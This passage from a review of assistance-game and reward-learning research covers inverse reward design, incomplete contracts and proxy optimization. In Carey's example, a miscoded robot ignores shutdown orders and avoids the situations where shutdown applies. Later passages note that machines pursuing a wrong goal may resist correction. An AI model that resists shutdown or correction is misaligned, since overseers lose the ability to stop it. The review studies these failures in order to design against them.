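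Later methods try to repair the feature list as well. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) estimates how well its features explain what a person does, and when the estimate falls below a threshold, it starts learning a new feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that the robot knows of but people have not demonstrated clearly. A feature that people care about and demonstrate well varies little between demonstrations, so when a feature varies widely, the robot says it is unsure about that feature and asks for another demonstration. This recovered the reward better than asking at random.

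People can also name the missing feature. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on her laptop. A language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes features that don't matter. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when one was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, on a scale from 0 (worst behaviour) to 1 (best).

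Irrelevant features can also do more harm than they did in Milli and colleagues' simulations. When demonstrations are scarce, a robot may mistake a coincidence for something the person wants. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses this problem by using a language model to work out from instructions which features to ignore. Spoken corrections only help if someone notices what the robot is doing wrong and can describe it, which is easier when the problem is a coffee cup near a laptop than when it is regret about years spent on a website.

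### A sign error that disables the off switch

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objects that the error that makes a robot dangerous may also remove its reason to accept correction. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

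A faulty robot expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the remaining cases, so the game has a negative expected value for her however she plays.

Suppose she can order the robot to shut down, which gives a reward of 0, after it has started on the risky course but before the harm occurs. The faulty robot ignores her because it expects a reward of at least 2 from carrying on. It is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that carrying on is better under either value, so nothing she could tell it about θ would change its choice.

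Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes this. She can order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty one 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the shutdown order applies if it can, which makes the expected value negative again.

Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even working robots shut down, so they achieve nothing. Compensating the robot through utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off than going along, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

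The theorems about obedience and the off switch assume that the robot has the beliefs about reward that a correct model would give it. Carey's faulty robot has different beliefs, and more evidence cannot correct them because the robot interprets all evidence using the same faulty formula.

Milli and colleagues' test for missing features can fail in a similar way. A robot's software might treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always perform the bad one. The robot would predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, pass the test, and then perform the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and that the robot has no reason to remove. He thinks it is feasible to describe such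 a system within CIRL.

Filan also worried about what he called calculated deference, in which the robot weighs each order against its own estimate of what is best. He would rather have a robot that obeys even when it thinks the order is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that the choice depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. For a self-driving car, they may have done this well enough for calculated deference. Where they are less sure, the robot should defer strictly, at least for a long initial period.

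He argued that this policy follows from the game. If the robot allows for features it has not identified, it has many more reward functions to consider and needs much more information from the human before its own judgement is useful. This works when the robot's model includes the possibility of unidentified features. If only the designers consider that possibility, they have to impose deference from outside, as Carey's hard-coded shutdown does. Designers who have overlooked a feature may also believe they have found them all.

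### People who are still learning what they like

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of an alien who has never tried tea or coffee. If the alien chooses tea, a robot should not conclude that the alien prefers it. Letting preferences change does not remove the problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a new θ in every round, but the human in their model always knows the current one.

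*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who has to learn what she prefers. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs. In each round, the human names the arm she wants. The robot sees her choice and pulls that arm or a different one, and only she sees the payoff. The experiments used four arms and 50 rounds, and each arm had a fixed probability of paying 1 and otherwise paid 0.

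If she already knows which arm is best and only slips occasionally, the robot can pull the arm she has named most often. But if she is still learning, she may have bad luck with a good arm early on and stop naming it. The robot then never pulls that arm, so she never finds out that she was wrong. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck on the worse arm forever. A robot that knows she is learning can prevent this by making her try every arm from time to time.

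In one variant, the robot had to decide in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to pull the arms evenly at first so that she could find out how rewarding each one was, then watch what she chose, and finally pull the arm she seemed to like best.

The humans were computer programs with various learning strategies. For each strategy, the table gives the change in total payoff compared with having no robot.

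| Human's strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might still prove good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

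When the robot wrongly assumed that the human already knew what she wanted, its help was worse than no help for four of the five strategies she might use. The exception matters because other researchers have used that strategy to model how real people play these games. A robot did not need exactly the right model of how the human learns. One trained to help a human who usually picks the best arm so far helped with all of the first four strategies.

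The human who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss plays poorly alone. With the robot's help, she came within 3.5 points of what the best arm would have earned, while the best unassisted learner came within 3.2. The robot can infer from her choices exactly what reward the last pull gave, so it can do the learning for her. The pair's success depends on how much her behaviour reveals to the robot, which may have little to do with how well she would do without help.

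### When the two players use different codes

Filan pointed out that if the human can type, one solution to a CIRL game is for her to write down her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell said that even movements in a maze could serve as a code. With three options at each step (left, right or stay), 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion different sequences. The players could agree on a different reward function for each, so the human could convey more than the robot would learn from watching her just walk to her goal.

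But if the robot decodes the message wrongly, nothing limits the damage. A small mismatch, such as the wrong sign in Carey's example, can make it pursue the opposite of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell said that using a code turns the problem of specifying preferences into "a preference specification specification problem". Learning from a demonstration requires only that people roughly do what they want. They make mistakes, but the resulting loss is limited if they make fewer when more is at stake.

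A milder version of this problem arises when a robot does not know whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may use the pavement but is unsure about the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to reach her goal might take either route, but a teacher would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that expects a teacher will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the grass is off limits.

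Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does worse when it wrongly expects a person to teach it than when it fails to expect teaching from a person who does teach. If the person isn't teaching and the robot doesn't expect her to, she can improve the result by starting to teach, even if the robot doesn't change. But if only the robot changes, and starts to expect teaching, the result gets worse because the robot is no longer using its best response to her behavior.

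They then used data from 60 people who had played a grid game, some for points and some also to teach a learner. The robot that expected no teaching guessed the reward correctly slightly more often, even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people differ in how much they teach, but the robot did no better when they had it estimate this for each person.

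Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their block-building example, suppose the robot initially gives shape A a 20% chance and shape B an 80% chance. A robot that expects no teaching always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. A robot that expects teaching is always right if the person uses the code. If the person doesn't know the code and wants B, they put their block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds A. This lowers the robot's overall success rate with people who don't know the code to 60%.

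The robot that expects no teaching is therefore better on average with people who never learn the code. But the robot that expects teaching lets people correct it if they can find out how it interprets their actions.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

When a person gives an order that the robot's model cannot explain, she may have made a mistake, or she may care about something the model leaves out. Filan asked whether the robot could tell which, and Hadfield-Menell said that in some cases it could not. For example, a pattern of firing neurons might predict what someone will do next. The pattern could be her anticipation of ice cream, which reflects a goal, or it could trigger a tic that she dislikes and cannot stop. Observation can show that the pattern causes the behaviour but not whether she wants the result.

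In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even a robot that knows what she would do in every situation cannot work out which reward function and planner are hers. She might want what her behaviour achieves and be good at getting it, want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or want nothing and act by rote.

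Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because these three absurd ones are among the simplest, and a realistic account of her biases is more complicated. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the realistic account also produces one that is about as simple but has exactly the opposite values. The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes, and it cannot learn all of these from observation.

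Partial knowledge of human error can still help. People prefer immediate rewards in ways that standard models don't capture, and many dislike risk. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that no realistic model of behaviour will be entirely right, so they ask how much error reward inference can tolerate. One experiment they cite found that a wrong model of people can badly distort the inferred reward, but that the distortion shrinks as the model improves.

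Systems trained on human ratings face the same difficulty. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when feedback is misleading in some fraction of situations, a learner that can ask only a limited number of questions must lose value in those situations, because the answers barely distinguish between possible sets of human goals. The learner can overcome this if it is given information about which situations those are, so that it can direct its questions there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists objectives that withstand such errors among the field's most important open problems.

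Asking more questions also burdens people. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that people produce normative information by thinking about what they want and what kind of person they would like to be, which takes time and can be psychologically hard. Even the best solution to an assistance game may therefore leave part of the human's goal unknown, because finding it out would take more of her time and effort than it is worth.

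The research he was most excited about in 2021 would build this into CIRL by letting the human decide how hard to think. The robot might then have to convince her that a question deserves her attention before she could give it a useful answer. He was thinking of recommender systems. It makes sense to click on a link without much thought if the only risk is one bad article, but a click that also determines which links the person will see later deserves more thought than most people give it. A system that learns from quick clicks may therefore learn little about what people would want on reflection.

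## Stated goals as evidence: inverse reward design and incomplete contracts

Engineers usually think hard about the reward functions they write, whereas people click on links without much thought. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell suggested that AI researchers came to rely on reward functions because they carry so much information about goals. A robot that takes a reward function literally will act on its designer's mistakes, but one that ignores it loses some of its best evidence about what the designer wants.

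*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer writes a proxy reward that makes the robot behave well in a training environment. When the robot is then used in a different environment, it infers her goals from the proxy. This is an assistance game in which the human moves first by writing a reward function.

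Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that makes household robots. It fills a warehouse with model living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot tidies all of them properly. The final reward function is good evidence about how people want such rooms tidied, but poor evidence about things the warehouse did not contain, because the engineers never had to get the reward right for those things.

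### Reading a reward function in context

The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in training. Let θ be the true weights on the features, $\tilde\theta$ the weights she writes down, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \tilde\phi\big).$$

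Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot collects, on average, when it follows the proxy in training, so $\theta^\top\tilde\phi$ is the true value of that behaviour. β is the designer's reliability. If it is zero, she picks a proxy at random, and the higher it is, the more surely she picks one that works well. (In the off-switch game, a higher β meant more mistakes.)

Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

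$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta).$$

$P(\theta)$ is the prior, and $Z(\theta)$ adds up the exponential term over every proxy she could have written. Dividing by $Z(\theta)$ stops the robot from favouring reward functions that score everything highly. An exact calculation would require working out how the robot behaves under every possible proxy, so the researchers approximate it. In one version, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats this behaviour as if someone had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

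Suppose the training environment has dirt and grass but no lava. The weight on lava then doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the robot can't learn anything about it from the proxy and has only its prior. Suppose the prior makes that weight equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and each step gives a reward of −1. The robot can reach its goal in 4 steps by crossing one lava cell, or in 8 steps by going round.

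| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward crosses the lava, even though it accounts for having no information about lava, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour and would do so even if the detour were 13 steps long.

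Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered the lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had direct indicators of the terrain. One version added lava to the test map. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally might head for the lava as its target. A robot using inverse reward design could infer that the designer might have meant either sensor's reading, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

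In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator. It saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and the typical values of those numbers depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. She either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three terrains, or trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned her rewards to its outputs.

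The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions and did better than the literal robot in the harder ones. Results with the fitted reward were much like those in the simple versions, but every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, and using it also made it harder for the robot to work out what it should be unsure about.

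No real engineers took part, and the researchers either drew the proxies at random or fixed them in advance. The model also treats a designer's errors as independent, but a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

### What to do when unsure

Adding 100 to the reward of everything the robot could do would not change which option is best, so the robot cannot tell from behaviour whether the true reward function includes that extra 100. But the extra 100 can change the result of worst-case planning. Suppose the robot's inference adds 100 to the reward function in which lava is bad, and nothing to the other two. Crossing is now worth 86, −4 or +6, and the detour 92, −8 or −8. The worst case is −4 for crossing and −8 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava.

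Hadfield-Menell said his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and it took him a long time to find out why. He initially told Filan that these arbitrary constants also spoil planning for the average. Filan objected that they raise the average of every option equally. In the example, crossing rises from −4 to 29.3 and the detour from −8 to 25.3, so crossing still leads by 4. Hadfield-Menell conceded that Filan might be right.

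To fix worst-case planning, the designer picks a reference point to which all the reward functions must assign the same value. If she picks the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will try to stay where it is. If she picks its average behaviour in training, it will try to do something similar again. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training map, but the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Staying still, for example, is sensible on a lawn but dangerous on a motorway. Hadfield-Menell concluded that a designer who wants a robot to act differently when it doesn't know what to do must specify how it should act in that case.

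Filan also asked why the robot should not just maximize expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that this would differ little from following the proxy literally. He defended caution as a shortcut for the belief, which is hard to write down, that unforeseen things are more often disastrous than wonderful. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely in both directions would not be enough, because the good and bad surprises would cancel out. The prior has to be skewed toward bad outcomes. In the example, if the bad value for lava were −40 instead of −10, the average robot would take the detour too.

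Caution also makes the robot miss good surprises, since it would avoid unfamiliar terrain even if that terrain were a giant pot of gold. The inference uses linear rewards and needs a prior that includes something close to the truth, so missing features are a problem here too. If Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would capture what the designer wants.

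### Predictability and asking questions

Filan compared Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, with Google's search engine, which tries to work out what he meant. He finds Emacs much easier to predict and would like powerful AI systems to be predictable too. Hadfield-Menell answered that Emacs can do far fewer things, and that in complex settings predictable often means "predictably bad". To predict a system that can behave in many ways, a person has to supply enough information to pick out the right behaviour in advance.

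He added that the designer can use the reference point to specify predictable behaviour. This works only when the robot detects that it is unsure, which was harder in the version of Lavaland that used a classifier.

A robot that is unsure can also ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 non-stop. Overnight flights have caused no problems so far, so she forgets to penalize them, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

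Ordinary inverse reward design reveals only that the $7 flight was best. In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the second shows that avoiding the night is worth more than $2 to her. A perfectly rational designer can give only five different answers when picking the best of five reward functions, but her pairwise comparisons can reveal any of 120 orderings. In simulations with an artificial designer, asking about small sets of randomly chosen options outperformed the original method after as few as five questions, and selecting the questions expected to be most informative worked better still.

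These questions all concern the training environment, so the robot cannot learn about lava from them if it has never seen any. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it encounters in deployment and asks about those, planning cautiously until it has learned enough. In simulations, it adapted quickly to new features. The method requires more work from the person, who must answer each question separately for every environment in the batch.

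### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell described a reward function as, in effect, a contract between a designer and a machine. He mentioned contracts people had signed before the COVID lockdowns, which covered a pandemic only loosely, if at all, through clauses about acts of God. Economists and lawyers call such contracts incomplete and have studied for decades how people manage with them.

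*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to AI. In one of its examples, someone agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties do not intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

Contracts are incomplete partly because people cannot foresee everything, and writing terms for unlikely events can cost more than it is worth. Courts also cannot verify some of the things the parties care about. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, run out of time, want things that no known method can teach a machine, or plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield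 conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should design with them in mind.

One lesson from economics is that rewarding easily measured work can harm work that is harder to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car can measure its speed easily but its cooperation with other drivers only poorly, so she may get better results by rewarding speed less precisely than she could.

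Courts and social norms fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases would knock the vase over.

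To do what the worker does, an AI system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider giving it a list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods. The system would need to learn how a group judges such cases, which is different from learning one person's preferences.

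The analogy between machines and workers is imperfect. Workers have interests of their own, so employers have to give them incentives, whereas a machine in principle has only the goal its designer gives it. This difference shrinks when the written goal isn't the intended one, because the machine may then gain by resisting correction. Fines and lost friendships are also hard to translate into penalties for a machine, so designers would have to build in something like guilt. Another remedy is to sell the business to the worker so that she bears all the consequences of her decisions. The equivalent for a machine would be to give it the true human utility function, which designers cannot write down.

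*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large language models. Companies often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the feedback covers only a small part of what users will ask. A model may learn to write long answers because raters preferred them, or recommend a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Stanczak and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with social norms, economic methods for dividing benefits fairly among groups, and rules that resemble contract law. These rules could be external, such as legal standards, or written principles that the model applies to its own answers. Stanczak and colleagues also want the people affected to help decide what the model should do where its goals are unclear.

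"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" deliberately leaves the technical details to others, so it offers a research programme more than a tested method. Language models make part of the task easier, since they learn from text full of judgements about right and wrong. But Hadfield-Menell observed in 2021 that a model trained to predict text does not treat those judgements as information about what it should do. A model could therefore predict that people would object to a broken vase and still ignore their objection when choosing how to act.

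### How much harm an incomplete goal can do

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that keeps optimizing an incomplete proxy for what a person cares about. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimization converges, it drives every attribute missing from the proxy to its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards.

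Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no value can fall below zero and that the system starts with values of 1, 5, 5 and 7, a total of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system might first trade some well-being for revenue and reach 5 on all four, which gives the best possible total, 20. But it can raise the proxy further by giving up diversity and well-being, until both are zero and revenue and engagement are each about 7.1. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

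The main theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that much utility must be compact. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

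In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds the first condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee any harm when the attributes cannot fall very far. If the recommender had started with 3 on each attribute, a total of 12, the same optimization would have improved the outcome. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do damage even when utility has such a limit.

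Neth's simpler condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The first recommender example meets this condition because a system with no diversity can reach a total of at most 17.3, less than the initial 18. When the condition holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started, although neither argument shows how soon.

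Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out, or people could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. The second works only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its goal. In the model, combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He thinks it is more realistic to stop the robot when things get worse, but this requires people to notice in time and the robot to let them stop it.

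A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay there and never pursue the real goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*) argue more generally that if a fixed goal scores only outcomes, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing it tends to cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an impractical amount of information. By a catastrophe they mean a result clearly worse than that of an untrained system acting more or less at random, such as a robot that falls over and lies there. An agent needs great competence to rearrange the world according to the wrong goal.

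Their lower bound on the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ has the form

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{d}{p}.$$

Here $d$ grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and $p$ is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer must list roughly a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that one is attainable. For an agent that manages an electricity grid's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

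The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that these may not help much if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they still treat the groups as independent, and human values have more structure than that. In Lavaland, a robot that learns the weight on lava learns something about every route that crosses it. How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on how much of what people value can be learned this way.

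Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can lead to better results than uninformed behaviour if the agent does not optimize it too hard. They suggest limiting systems' capabilities and having systems keep learning people's preferences while in use.

### Whose goals count

Hadfield-Menell also mentioned his work on multi-principal assistance games, in which the robot learns from several people at once instead of one. People may then have a reason to mislead it. Suppose two flatmates want the heating at 18 and 22 degrees, and the robot sets it to the average of their requests. If both are honest, they get 20. The one who wants 22 can get it by asking for 26. If the other responds by asking for 14, the temperature returns to 20, but neither flatmate is now requesting the temperature they want.

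Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, argue that a coherent measure of social welfare cannot rest only on how individuals rate their own well-being, even if they answer honestly. A society also has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and any decision will conflict with some people's values.

When Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how his research could do harm, he said that value alignment is "as dual use as a technology could be". A method that makes a machine do what one person wants also works for someone who wants to dominate others. Filan compared it to a power plant, which lets people do more of whatever they like. Hadfield-Menell replied that it was more like a power plant that people could build for themselves and use for their own purposes, and that those without power might then be treated very badly.

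Hadfield-Menell thought AI was arguably already reinforcing existing inequalities of power, and that better alignment could "supercharge" this. It could be harmful if Facebook became good at aligning its systems with itself while the public remained bad at aligning Facebook with the public. With much more powerful systems, one person might gain undue influence over the world's future, which he thought might be fundamentally immoral. He suggested that researchers may need methods that can align a system with a group but not with an individual, though he admitted the idea was still vague.
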